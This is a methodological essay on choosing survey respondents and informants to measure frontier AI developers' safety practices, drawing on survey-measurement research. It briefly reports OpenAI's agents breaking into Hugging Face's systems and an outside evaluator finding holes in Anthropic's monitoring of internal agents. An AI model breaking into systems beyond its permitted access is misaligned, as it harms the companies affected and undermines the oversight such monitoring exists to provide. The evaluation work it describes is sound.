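# Choosing respondents for surveys of frontier AI developers' safety practices

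## Safety practices and the people who report on them

Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models for dangerous abilities, restrict what the models may do, monitor how people use them and respond to accidents. Most of this work happens out of public view, so researchers and regulators who want to know about it often have to ask. They could send a questionnaire to a company's official representatives, its employees, its contractors and suppliers, people affected by its models, or outsiders who have learned something from insiders. Each group sees a different part of the company, so the results depend on which groups they choose.

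For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked nine companies essentially whether they finish outside safety tests before their own staff start to use a new model widely. OpenAI answered that the tests came after. The institute counted a model as in broad internal use once many teams had access for normal work, and distinguished this from "development access", where only the teams testing or building the model can use it. The order matters because staff may work with a model long before the public does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, in internal use from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The paper adds that internal models often have access to training infrastructure,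 security controls and private code, and that staff sometimes use variants without the safety filters in the public version.

A policy officer answering the survey knows what the company's safety documents require and perhaps when the outside test reports arrived, but may have only a rough idea of when access to the model spread within the company. An engineer remembers the morning the model appeared in her coding tools, but may never have heard of an outside test.

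A tester knows when his access began and ended and which version he had, but that version may not be the one the survey asks about. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) states that outside groups tested an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro for some weeks, sending it prompts without seeing its inner workings, and that this testing programme did not cover the final version. A tester in that position could truthfully say that he finished in good time and still know nothing about the model that staff were using by then. An ordinary user first uses the model on release day or later, so she can describe her own experience with it but not what happened in the months before.

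So the researcher might collect a "before", an "after", another "before" and a "don't know", with nobody lying.

A respondent is anyone who answers a survey. An informant is a respondent who reports on the organisation rather than on himself or herself, and the same person can do both in one survey. An engineer who gives the date on which she got access to a model is talking about herself, but when she says that the company always tests first, she is an informant and may be repeating something from a staff meeting. An official response is an answer in the company's name, which several departments have usually assembled and approved. An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests a developer's model but is not part of the developer. An informed intermediary is an outsider who knows about a developer's practices from insiders or documents rather than from taking part in them, such as a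 journalist with leaked files or a lawyer who advises departing staff. The label depends on the question. A tester at an outside evaluator has first-hand knowledge of his own tests, but if he knows when staff got the model only because an engineer told him, he is an intermediary on that point.

### Rule, conduct, climate and outcome

A safety practice is something a developer does to find, reduce or respond to risks from its models, as distinct from what it says it will do. The question about outside tests blurs this distinction because each respondent can choose which of at least four things to report on.

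The written rule is the easiest to study because many developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks they look for and what they will do if they find them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores these documents item by item. On the item about proof that safeguards are sufficient, one framework gets 25% because it defines a process for giving such proof, but only for models that the company is not considering for release. Anyone with the document can check that score, but the document doesn't show whether staff have ever run the process.

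Conduct means what staff did. For outside tests, the relevant conduct can be established from two dates for one named model, the day the last outside test ended and the day many teams got access. Asking for those dates will get fewer answers than asking "do you test first?", but the answers will be better because respondents either know the dates or notice that they don't.

The working climate, meaning whether people feel able to raise concerns, also matters. If an engineer notices that access opened a week before the tests ended, does she say so, and what does she expect to happen to her if she does? A good written policy doesn't settle this. The Future of Life Institute grades the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy separately from its reporting culture. It called Meta's policy scores reasonable but said that the company undermined its policies by enforcing a non-disparagement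 agreement (a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company) and by suppressing dissent in other ways. Anonymous staff surveys are one way to ask about climate, while a company's official response is a poor one.

The outcome is what happened, such as whether a model caused harm or whether the controls would have caught it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where conduct and outcome did not match. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, an outside evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its in-house AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A month earlier, Anthropic could truthfully have told a survey that it monitored its agents, but a reader would have been wrong to conclude that the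 monitoring had no serious holes. Conversely, a developer could skip its tests and still have a year without incidents, and a survey of incidents alone would rate it well.

Strictly speaking, only conduct is the safety practice. The other three are worth measuring for their own sake, but it is an error to measure one of them and report it as conduct. This error is most likely with the rule, because it is easy to ask about and the people whose job is to answer questionnaires know it best.

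### What developers do and what they should do

A survey question can also shift from descriptive, about what developers do, to normative, about what they should do. Readers are sometimes tempted to treat agreement that developers should do something as evidence that they do it.

The best-known example comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to take a survey in April and May 2023, and 51 replied. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the researchers define as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. "AGI labs" are the companies that try to build it, plus a few that do similar research. Respondents rated 50 statements, all about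 what labs should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Nearly all respondents (98%) agreed that labs should conduct risk assessments before they deploy powerful models.

The 98% agreement does not show how many labs were assessing risks before deployment at the time. Respondents who ticked "strongly agree" could have worked at a lab that assessed every model or at one that assessed none. Schuett and colleagues found it unclear how far individual labs already followed the practices, and thought it unlikely that any lab followed all of them well enough. Respondents favoured a board risk committee (mean 1.4), a chief risk officer (1.4) and an internal audit team (1.3), but as far as the researchers could tell from public information, the labs had none of the three. Risk assessments before training got a mean of 1.6, but the researchers found no public information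 about whether labs carried them out.

The full list of survey statements in *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, includes one related to the question about outside tests: labs should treat internal deployments much like external ones and, in particular, assess the risks first. It ranked 45th out of 50, with a mean of 1.0, or "somewhat agree". This is useful evidence of expert opinion in 2023, but it doesn't show what any lab did with its next model.

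None of this counts against the GovAI survey, which was meant to help the field agree on good practice when little had been settled. (The researchers also suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, since it is easier to favour "red teaming", or deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, than a particular amount of it.) But questions about what labs should do and questions about what they actually do call for different respondents. A professor who has never been inside a lab can have a well-grounded opinion on whether labs should commission outside audits, but to say whether they do, she would need access or a source who has it. A survey that borrows GovAI's vocabulary to describe what labs do should also change the definition of "safety and governance practices", which covers internal policies as well as processes and structures. Under that definition, a company could report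 a practice when all it has is a written policy.

### Validity, reliability and two kinds of bias

A researcher who has decided to study conduct and asks descriptive questions about it can still get wrong answers. It helps to name the kinds of error.

Validity is the degree to which an answer measures the practice the researcher wanted to measure. If a researcher asks "Do you have a process for outside testing before internal use?" and counts each "yes" as a test that took place, the answers have low validity even if they are all true.

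Reliability is the degree to which repeated or parallel measurements agree, whether or not they are right. Three policy officers who have read the same framework will all answer "before", which is perfect reliability. But all three will be wrong if the launch team opened access early and told no one in the policy department. People tend to find agreement reassuring, but here it shows only that the officers read the same document.

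Position bias is error that people in the same role share. If a developer gives its safety staff a new model two weeks before everyone else, many of them will say wide use began the day they got it, because everyone around them got it then too. Surveying four hundred of them instead of forty gives a steadier average that is still about two weeks off. Opinions can also differ by role, as they did in the GovAI data. Respondents from AI labs gave the 50 statements a mean of 1.54, those from civil society 1.36 and those from academia 1.16, while the mean for the whole sample was 1.39. An opinion is not an error in itself, but a researcher who wanted the view of the field and invited only lab staff would have ended up near 1.54, however many they invited. The groups were small (25, 13 and 13 people), and no single statement showed a significant difference, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

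Nonresponse bias arises when those who answer differ from those who don't. The 98% agreement in the GovAI survey represents 50 of 51 respondents. Another 41 people received an invitation but did not reply. If none of them would have agreed, the share among all 92 would be 54%; if all of them would have, it would be 99%. The low figure is hardly credible for a statement this mild, but that judgment relies on background knowledge because the survey data can't rule it out. Schuett and colleagues warn that the people who chose to take part may not represent everyone they invited. Surveys of companies face the same problem with fewer units. Four of the nine developers, nearly the same proportion, did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 questionnaire, and each missing response leaves out a whole company.

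More reminders or a promise of anonymity may reduce nonresponse bias by persuading more people to respond. They do not reduce position bias, which researchers can detect only by surveying people in other roles.

### Why there is seldom a record to compare with

In principle, a researcher could measure validity directly by comparing answers with what happened. For the question about outside tests, this would mean checking answers against access logs and the dates of test reports, which companies normally keep internal.

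Outside evaluators have mostly not seen such records either. Charnock and colleagues explain that third-party evaluators have typically tested models through an external interface, without access to the developer's live internal systems. Outsiders often have to guess even how long a developer has used a model internally. For GPT-5, Delaney and colleagues based their estimate on METR's access to the model, which began three weeks before release, and they note that internal testing may have begun earlier.

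Published documents fill only some of the gap. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* covers an index of 30 AI agents. The developers of 25 agents disclose no internal safety results, and the developers of 23 give no data from third-party testing. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic score of how much developers publish about their main models, fell from an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, as Exame reported in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The criteria changed between the two editions, which may explain part of the drop. New laws require some further disclosure. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to report on those risks regularly, by default every three months. However, developers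 write these reports themselves, and Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for the plan behind them. The Future of Life Institute, which grades developers, says it cannot independently verify what companies claim and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

Earlier research is a limited substitute. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed about five years of empirical work on practitioners and found the results scattered across studies of different roles, organisations and interventions. This makes it hard to compare an engineer's and a policy officer's accounts of the same practice at the same firm, which would show how much the choice of respondent matters.

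Independent evaluators have begun to get better access to frontier developers. In an embedded assessment, they get something close to an employee's access to systems, staff and documents. METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer during three weeks at Anthropic. A second followed in July and August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. METR and Redwood Research, a research group, spent six days at OpenAI, but they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues report that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting more such assessments. If they do, it will become possible to check some survey answers, at least for the systems that the evaluators examine.

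Until then, researchers mostly have to compare answers with other answers. Doing this well is called triangulation, which means checking one source against others whose errors have different causes. If the engineer says from memory that access opened on 3 March, and the tester says his contract ran until 20 March, their answers together make a decent case that the tests came after access opened. If both got their dates from the same company memo, the second answer adds almost nothing to the first.

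## Working out who could know the answer

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether developers monitor how their staff use new models, and drafts the question "Does your company adequately monitor internal use of its models?" Almost anyone at the company could answer it, which suggests a problem with the question. They would have to decide what counts as monitoring, average over every model and every month, and then judge whether the result is adequate. Two people who saw the same events could easily give opposite answers. *On Measuring Organizational Relationships* (Papoutsakis, 2008) lists both difficulties among the sources of error in informants' reports: questions that call for a complex social judgement, and questions that make people add up many events, persons or departments in their heads.

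It works better to start from the events and go back to the people who were there.

### From a vague question to a list of witnesses

The first step is to split the question into single facts, each with a date and a named model. The monitoring question might become these three, where M stands for the model's name:

1. On 1 June 2026, did the company record what staff typed into M through the in-house coding tool, and what M did in response? (All of it, some of it, none of it, don't know.)
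2. Between 1 and 30 June 2026, how many alerts from those records did you review yourself?
3. Think of the last of those alerts that you considered serious. Did anyone restrict M's access or the user's access within 24 hours?

With the word "adequately" removed, the researcher judges whether the monitoring was good enough, and she can apply the same standard to every company. The answers should also depend less on who gives them. Flynn, Pagell and Fugate (2017) report in *Survey research design in supply chain management* that objective measures tend to be much the same from one informant as from several, while a single person's judgement of an organisation is quite unreliable. The drawback is that the question covers less, and June may have been a good month. One possible solution is to choose the month and the model at random after the event, so that nobody could have prepared for it.

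The second step is to list the people with first-hand knowledge of each fact. For the first question, these are the engineers who run the coding tool and those who store its records; for the second, whoever was on the review rota in June; and for the third, the reviewer and the member of staff who did or didn't lose access. An outsider can build a rough list from job advertisements and the contributors named in technical reports, then ask one insider to correct it. Seniority is a poor guide to who knows the answer. Flynn and colleagues point out that higher-ranking informants do not necessarily give more accurate reports, and that even a chief executive can't observe a whole firm's operations.

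The third step is to strike out everyone who only heard about it. This removes the policy lead who wrote the monitoring rules, the head of safety who saw a slide about them, and the engineer on another team who assumes from a banner on her screen that the company records everything. All three may still be useful, because they may know who was on the rota. But their written answers to the three questions would look just like a witness's. Flynn and colleagues note that people who lack knowledge of a matter may pass on second-hand information or fill the gaps from imagination.

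The last step is to note what each remaining person gains or risks by giving each possible answer. Flynn and colleagues list fear for one's career as something that makes inaccurate answers worse. An engineer risks nothing by saying that the records were complete, but perhaps risks her job by saying that they had a two-week gap, so the researcher has more reason to believe her if she reports the gap. A reviewer in a dispute with his manager might have the opposite incentive.

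### What each group can see

The table below applies the second and third steps to eight practices. The ratings are the author's own, based on what each role usually involves, and nobody has tested them against company records. "First-hand" means some people in the group normally take part in or watch the event. "Partial" means they see part of it, or only their own case. "None" means they could only have read or heard about it. Model weights are the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Data work is writing, labelling and checking training material, and developers often contract this work out to other firms.

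| Practice and the fact to establish | Official representatives | Evaluation staff | Other staff | Contractors | Outside evaluators | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release: which tests ended before launch day | Partial | First-hand | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Changes after testing: how the released version differed from the tested one | None | Partial | First-hand | None | Partial | None |
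| Logging of internal use: what the company recorded on a given day | None | Partial | First-hand | None | None | None |
| Emergency drills: whether one took place and who joined in | Partial | Partial | First-hand | None | None | None |
| Handling of staff concerns: what followed a particular complaint | First-hand | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Security of model weights: who could copy them on a given day | None | None | First-hand | Partial | None | None |
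| Conditions of data work: pay, hours and distressing material | None | None | Partial | First-hand | None | None |
| Response to user harm: what the company did after a particular report | First-hand | None | First-hand | Partial | None | Partial |

Official representatives do best on the two practices where lawyers and communications staff deal with individual cases. For half of the practices, they depend entirely on colleagues. This matters for a survey like the Future of Life Institute's, whose company questionnaire has 16 questions on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before release, three on internal deployment and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. A company lawyer could answer many of the whistleblowing questions without asking colleagues. For the three on internal deployment, she would probably have to ask an engineer, and the quality of the answer would depend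 on whether she chose the right engineer.

"Other staff" have first-hand knowledge in five of the eight rows, which makes them look like the best-informed group, but only a few people have that knowledge in each row, and they are different people each time. Suppose eight people at a company of 4,000 run the logging. A random sample of 200 employees would contain 0.4 of them on average, and about two samples in three would contain none. A large staff survey is a sensible way to study the working climate, because every employee has seen some of it first-hand. To find out what the company logged on 1 June, it is better to look for the eight people who run the logging.

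Answers from informants picked in this way do not give meaningful percentages, though. If five of the eight say that the records were complete, it would be wrong to report that 62.5% of staff think so, or that the records were 62.5% complete. The American aid agency USAID warned in its guide to interviews with key informants (people chosen for their special knowledge) that such interviews are unsuitable when the researcher needs quantitative data.

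Some entries would change if the question were worded differently. An outside evaluator gets "partial" in the first row because she saw only her own tests, but she would have first-hand knowledge if the question were only about those tests. Access can also change an entry. METR's tester at Anthropic, for example, gained at least partial knowledge of the company's internal monitoring.

### The selection problem

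A researcher who distrusts a single informant will want to ask several. Kumar, Stern and Anderson (1993), in *Conducting interorganizational research using key informants*, examined why so few researchers on relations between companies did this, and named two obstacles: choosing the informants and getting them to agree with one another. Van de Vijver and Ivens, in *An empirical analysis of multiple respondents' perceptual gaps in dyadic research*, describe the selection problem as the risk of larger errors from informants who know less about the matter. A researcher runs this risk if she has already found the best-placed person, because anyone she adds will know less.

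Averaging in a less reliable respondent's answer can make an estimate much worse. Suppose the best-placed engineer's memory of the day logging started has a typical error of two days, and her colleague's has a typical error of ten. If their errors are independent and neither tends to be early or late, the plain average of their two dates has a typical error of √(2² + 10²)/2, or about 5.1 days, so the researcher would have done better to ask the engineer alone. Weighting each date by the inverse of its squared error reduces the typical error to 1.96 days, which is only slightly better than the engineer's answer alone.

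Some researchers conclude from this that one good informant is enough, and cite Kumar and colleagues in support. Flynn and colleagues, who saw many such manuscripts as journal editors, object that these researchers overlook the article's main recommendation, which is to use several informants without assuming that they all see things alike. They add that few researchers check whether a second competent informant is hard to find. I expect the answer to vary by practice at an AI company. A dozen people may know when a drill took place, while perhaps two know who could copy the weights.

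As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues propose verifying each informant's competence. It is worth also deciding how to treat weak informants, because Van Bruggen, Lilien and Kacker (2002), in *Informants in Organizational Marketing Research*, found that when informants disagree, weighting their answers by competence or confidence gives better estimates than simple averaging.

Van de Vijver and Ivens studied three pairs of large companies that traded with each other. A contact person at each company helped draw up a list of around 15 suitable informants and sent out the questionnaires and reminders, and 82 of 89 people replied. A researcher who tried this at a frontier developer might get a similarly high response rate, but the company would have helped choose the people reporting on its conduct, and they would know that the company knew who they were. It is safer to ask the contact which teams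 saw an event and then choose the people independently.

### Screening for competence

Common screening questions cover job title, years of experience and self-rated expertise. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, used all three when they surveyed people who guard organisations against cyberattacks. Such questions suit a survey of general practice, but a security engineer with ten years' experience who was on leave in June knows nothing about the June alerts. For single facts, the screening has to be about the fact:

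- Which team were you in between 1 and 30 June 2026, and what was your job there?
- From what date to what date could you use M, or see the records about it?
- Did you do this yourself, watch someone else do it, or neither?
- How do you know the answer? (I did it; I saw it; I looked at the log; I read a report; a colleague told me; I am going by how we usually work.)

The last two items belong next to each factual question, because the same person can have first-hand knowledge of one matter and not of the next. The item on how people know needs particular care. According to *How informants report about interorganizational relationships*, research on multiple informants had concentrated on measuring how much their reports vary and had neglected how or why they vary. An answer that rests on "a colleague told me" is best treated as a reason to contact that colleague. "How we usually work" describes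 the rule, and the researcher should not count it as evidence of conduct.

Every question also needs a "don't know" option, so that people don't guess, and a separate option for "I know but can't say". Without the second option, an engineer under a confidentiality agreement has to tick "don't know", and the researcher will wrongly rule her out as a witness. None of this will reveal whether someone is lying about having been there. A few control questions to which the researcher already knows the answer can help, especially with outsiders.

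Before surveying 112 manufacturing groups at 51 companies, Papoutsakis tested the questionnaire. He limited it to twelve questions for one set of managers and nine for another, and referred to each department by its real name. These names matter at AI companies too, where "the safety team" could mean any of several groups.

If a survey has many yes/no questions, how often respondents agree gives some indication of who knows the answers. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presents a model that estimates both the right answers and how much each informant knows, for anthropologists who start out knowing neither. In the simplest case, each informant either knows an answer or tosses a coin. If A knows a share *a* of the answers and B knows a share *b*, they agree whenever both know and half the time otherwise, so they agree on (1 + *ab*)/2 of the questions. Suppose A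 and B agree on 90% of the questions, A and C on 80%, and B and C on 74%. Then *ab* = 0.8, *ac* = 0.6 and *bc* = 0.48, which gives *a* = 1, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.6, so A knows the most.

The calculation works only if people make errors independently. If policy officers all answered from the same framework, it would rate them as perfectly informed whether or not they were right. So the calculation can supplement the question about how people know, but can't replace that question.

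### Why a language model cannot stand in

Screening shrinks the list, and the people left on it are busy and often bound to secrecy. A survey team could try to make up for missing respondents by telling a language model to answer as "a security engineer at a frontier developer". Giarimpampa and colleagues tested this idea in a field with similar recruiting problems. Six professionals from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, answered a questionnaire on their use of AI. The researchers then gave six models each person's background, such as role and industry, but no sample answers. Each model answered the questionnaire as each person ten times, producing 60 simulated respondents per model.

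The simulated answers matched the human ones poorly, and in most cases the overall similarity score was zero. The professionals disagreed a good deal among themselves, while the models tended to give moderate answers and generic best practice. The researchers also had the models simulate the results of an annual industry survey for 2017 to 2025 (there was no report for 2020). The simulated results were similar from run to run but did not follow the year-to-year changes in the real answers. They were no closer to the real answers for years before the end of a model's training than for later ones.

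Six people are a very small comparison group, and they differed so much that a simulated analyst who matched none of them might still have resembled a seventh. The models, which included GPT-4, GPT-4o and two small versions of Llama, were also old or small by the standards of late 2026. Newer models may well imitate professionals better.

But better imitation would not help with the three questions about M. Unless someone has published what the company logged on 1 June, a model has no way to know it, however well it captures the way engineers talk. A drift towards best practice would do particular damage in a safety survey, because the invented answers would read like compliance. (An AI agent with permission to search the company's logs is a different case, since it would be reading a record.)

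Giarimpampa and colleagues accept simulated respondents for trying out a questionnaire, which is sensible. A researcher could give a model the original question about "adequate" monitoring, have it answer in twenty different roles, and see how many meanings of "monitor" appear in the answers. She could then write a better question for the few engineers who were there.

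## How much results change with the respondent

A survey team can send a question to a company's press office in an afternoon, but finding the few engineers with first-hand knowledge might take weeks. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how different the answers would be. Researchers in other fields have measured this by asking several people the same questions about the same organisation, and the differences are often large. Sometimes people disagree about a single fact, so at least one of them is wrong, but sometimes they have had different experiences and are all correct.

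### Separating the firm from the informant

Lynn Phillips, a marketing researcher, used a method that tells informants' errors apart from real differences between firms. For *Assessing Measurement Error in Key Informant Reports* (1981), Phillips collected reports from several informants in each of 506 wholesale firms and treated every report as a sum:

report = property of the firm + informant bias + random error

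Informant bias is a respondent's tendency to skew answers in the same direction across many questions, for instance by describing everything about their employer favorably. Random error affects only one answer, as when a respondent misreads a line.

Researchers can't separate the three parts of a single answer, but they can estimate them from the correlations between answers. In an invented example, a head of security and an engineer at each of many companies rate two practices, the logging of internal use and the protection of model weights, and all ratings have the same spread. Across companies, the two people's ratings of logging correlate at 0.50. If their errors are unrelated, only the property itself can produce that correlation, so it accounts for 50% of the variance in either rating. The head of security's rating of logging correlates at 0.35 with her own rating of weight protection,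 but at only 0.15 with the engineer's. The 0.15 arises because companies that log well also tend to protect their weights well. The extra 0.20 appears only when the same person gives both ratings, so informant bias accounts for 20% of the variance. The remaining 30% is random error.

The calculation misses two sources of error. If both people took their answers from the same safety framework, it would count their shared mistakes as a property of the company. A particular measure can also itself affect the answers, whoever gives them, a related problem that Anderson (1985) addressed in *A Measurement Model to Assess Measure-Specific Factors in Multiple-Informant Research*. If everyone misreads "logging" in the same way, for example, they will agree for that reason. Anderson built such effects into the model and warned that researchers who leave them out may overstate validity.

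The method also misses position bias that is the same at every company. If safety staff at every company report that wide use began two weeks earlier than it did, their dates will still correlate perfectly with the correct ones.

Phillips's analysis would be hard to repeat on frontier developers because there are so few of them. With 506 firms, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.43 to 0.56. With nine, the number the Future of Life Institute surveyed, the interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.87, which rules out very little. A researcher could get more cases by comparing model releases or teams instead of companies, but releases from one company have a lot in common, so they aren't fully independent.

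### Personnel managers who disagree about their own firm

The most detailed figures come from research on personnel practices, such as how a firm hires, trains and pays people. Many of these studies relied on one respondent per firm. In *Measurement Error in Research on Human Resource Decisions and Firm Performance*, Gerhart, Wright and colleagues (1998) tested how much answers differed between colleagues at the same firm. They surveyed 41 human resources (HR) managers, mostly vice presidents and directors, at 12 firms with an average of about 46,000 employees. The managers estimated what percentage of the workforce each of ten practices covered.

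The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in individual answers that comes from differences between firms. It is 1 when colleagues give identical answers and only firms differ, and 0 when two colleagues' answers are no more alike than those of two people from different firms. The average was 0.16 for practices affecting managers and professionals, and 0.20 for those affecting hourly workers. For the share of managers and professionals with access to a formal grievance procedure, it was 0.03, even though these respondents worked in the department that runs such procedures.

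Since each firm has only one true percentage, most of this disagreement has to be error. Some of it may come from the question, because a firm-wide percentage requires informants to add things up in their heads, which makes them unreliable. The same managers agreed far more on the number of employees per member of HR staff (0.83) and on payroll as a share of revenue (0.71). Gerhart and colleagues suggest that many firms regularly calculate and share these ratios. So a question with an objective answer may not help much if nobody in the firm has worked out that answer. The HR managers even agreed more about how effective their own department was (0.30 on average) than about which employees its practices covered. This qualifies Flynn and colleagues' finding that objective measures change little when several informants are used instead of one.

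The researchers could also compare departments' ratings of HR's effectiveness, because 52 line managers, who run the business units that HR serves, had rated it too. The average ratings from HR and line managers correlated at 0.52 across ten firms, too few to rule out a true correlation of zero. For one HR manager and one line manager picked at random, the expected correlation was 0.26. Some of the disagreement here may reflect a real difference between what HR staff deliver and what reaches line managers, so both groups could be describing the service accurately.

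Readers who see a claim of "high agreement" in a published survey should check how the researchers calculated it. For six of their measures, Gerhart and colleagues also used a second common index, which measures only how close answers are within a firm. It averaged 0.86, while the intraclass correlation for the same answers averaged 0.29. Nearly all managers reported an HR budget of 0.00 as a share of revenue, so managers within each firm agreed almost perfectly, but the intraclass correlation was only 0.01 because the firms barely differed. The intraclass correlation would also be useless in a survey of AI developers if every company really did have a whistleblowing policy and every respondent said so, even though all the answers were right. It is a good measure only when a survey is meant to rank companies or tell them apart.

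Random error can also hide a relationship that exists. Earlier studies had found that firms with markedly better personnel practices performed about 20% better. Correcting for the unreliability of a single respondent raised that estimate to 72%, which Gerhart and colleagues accept some readers will find implausible. The correction assumes that the error is purely random. If managers at profitable firms describe their practices more generously, the original 20% may already be too high. Similarly, if a survey found no link between developers' reported testing and their incidents, testing might make no difference or the answers might be too unreliable to show its effect.

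### Does the gap shrink under better conditions?

Huselid and Becker, whose own studies had used single respondents, objected that the firms were too big and varied for anyone to describe, and that adding less knowledgeable respondents lowers reliability. *Measurement Error in Research on Human Resources and Firm Performance* (Wright, Gardner and colleagues, 2000) tested the first objection with three more samples.

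When HR and line executives at 16 large corporations answered about one broad class of jobs instead of the whole workforce, the average intraclass correlation rose to 0.42. But a contact at each company distributed the questionnaires and may have picked like-minded colleagues, and two of the items with the highest agreement depended on a single unusual company. Some respondents phoned the researchers to say they were gathering data to answer accurately, which suggests that people will look things up if they take the question seriously.

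At some US commercial banks, the researchers compared the HR director's answers with those of one person who did the job in question, such as a teller or loan officer. Although the jobs were specific and most of the firms were smaller, the average fell back to 0.16.

The largest sample came from a food-service company divided into small businesses of about 500 employees each. In 33 of them, 3,445 employees filled in a questionnaire during working hours, and 30 of the 33 HR directors answered the same core questions about each type of job. The table shows six of the 14 items. The middle column shows how similar the answers were among employees in the same job, and the last column shows how closely the share of employees who reported a practice followed the director's answer.

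| Practice | Employees with one another (intraclass correlation) | Employees with HR director (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual bonuses or commissions | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Formal evaluation at least once a year | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| News of company goals at least quarterly | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Formal tests before hiring | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Structured interviews before hiring | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| A reasonable and fair complaint process | 0.05 | 0.06 |

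An employee who can earn a bonus probably knows it, because it affects her pay. She encounters the complaint process only if she complains, and whether it is "reasonable and fair" is partly a matter of judgement. So the item closest to a typical AI safety question, about what happens to people who raise concerns, did worst in both columns. On this evidence, we could infer little about what employees would report from the answers company representatives gave to the Future of Life Institute's questions on whistleblowing.

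The gaps in the table probably have several causes. The researchers counted "I don't know" as "no", so an employee who had never needed to complain was recorded as having no fair process. That part of the gap reflects ignorance, and a separate count of "don't know" answers would have shown how large it was. Two employees who disagreed about structured interviews could both be right if the firm had changed its hiring between their start dates. Wright and colleagues could not tell whether directors differed from employees because they were describing policies that were never put into practice or because they didn't know what happened in the workplace. The first would be a difference between rules and conduct, which is well worth finding, while the second would be a badly informed director. Telling them apart would require a record of what the managers did, or a witness to it.

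Wright and colleagues consider the food-service company close to the best possible case, since its units were small and alike and everyone answered about a clearly defined job. That view may be too pessimistic about informants, because when units resemble one another, the intraclass correlation falls even if people answer well, as it did with the HR budgets. Local managers had nearly full control over personnel matters, so the units could have differed, but nobody measured how much they did.

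Averaging the answers of all respondents in a job, about 18 people on average, raised typical reliability from 0.16 to 0.71. In the earlier study of HR managers, a second manager answering the same three items raised reliability from 0.27 to 0.42, while one manager answering 11 items instead of three would have reached only 0.36. Adding a second respondent at a developer is therefore more useful than giving the official contact a much longer questionnaire, as long as the second respondent knows the facts. Even in the food-service company, though, averaging did not make the employees and the director agree, since a total score based on all the employees' answers correlated at only 0.62 with the director's.

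The personnel managers had little reason to conceal anything, and the practices they described had probably existed for years. Staff at an AI developer may be bound by confidentiality agreements, and the practices they are asked about may have changed in the past week. Two engineers asked whether the company "currently" logs internal use could give different answers a week apart and both be right. Including a date and a model name in the question removes that source of disagreement, and respondents may well agree more about single facts than about percentages of 46,000 people. But it would be optimistic to assume that one policy officer describes safety testing more accurately than an HR vice president describes grievance procedures.

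### Conditions that change accuracy, and senior informants

Results for pay and hiring don't give a general accuracy rate for informants. In *What drives key informant accuracy?* (2012), Homburg and colleagues studied when informants are more or less accurate. To examine reliability, they gathered 127 studies from six marketing and management journals in which researchers had checked informants against additional sources. To examine validity, they analysed eight data sets with several informants per organisation. Their hypotheses concerned what the question measures, who the informant is, what the organisation is like and which industry it belongs to. They used the results to advise researchers on when to triangulate.

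If accuracy depends on the question, a single reliability score for a whole questionnaire makes little sense. The same official at a developer could easily give a reliable answer about a bonus scheme tied to safety targets and a nearly worthless one about how managers respond to complaints.

Researchers rely on seniority more than on any other characteristic when choosing informants. *An empirical assessment of key informant approaches in quantitative organizational research* reports two case studies from Ruhr University Bochum that tested this practice. The researchers asked well-informed top managers and the entire workforce to assess the organisation's dynamic capabilities, roughly its ability to change how it works when circumstances change. Groups of several informants gave more accurate assessments than single top managers, whether or not the informants in the group had management responsibility.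 The researchers conclude that survey designers might do better to decide how much error they can accept than to search for the single most knowledgeable person.

The advice to find the few engineers who ran the logging still holds, because the Bochum result bears mainly on questions about climate at an AI company, such as whether teams change course when a test turns out badly. Every employee sees part of an organisation's ability to change, so many partial views can add up to a better picture than a chief executive's.

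It is harder to say whether the managers' lower accuracy reflects error or a different experience of the organisation. A chief executive may see the organisation change quickly because people act quickly on her requests. Her answer would be wrong about the organisation as a whole, but it may be right about how fast her own requests go through. Two case studies are also limited evidence, and some staff at a fast-growing frontier developer may have joined too recently to have seen it change.

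### When different groups work under different conditions

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that BP set up an independent panel on safety at its US refineries and give it full access to data, company records and employee interviews. BP did so and paid for the panel, which former US Secretary of State James Baker led. Its members interviewed people, visited refineries, ran a survey and reviewed documents (Rodriguez et al., 2011).

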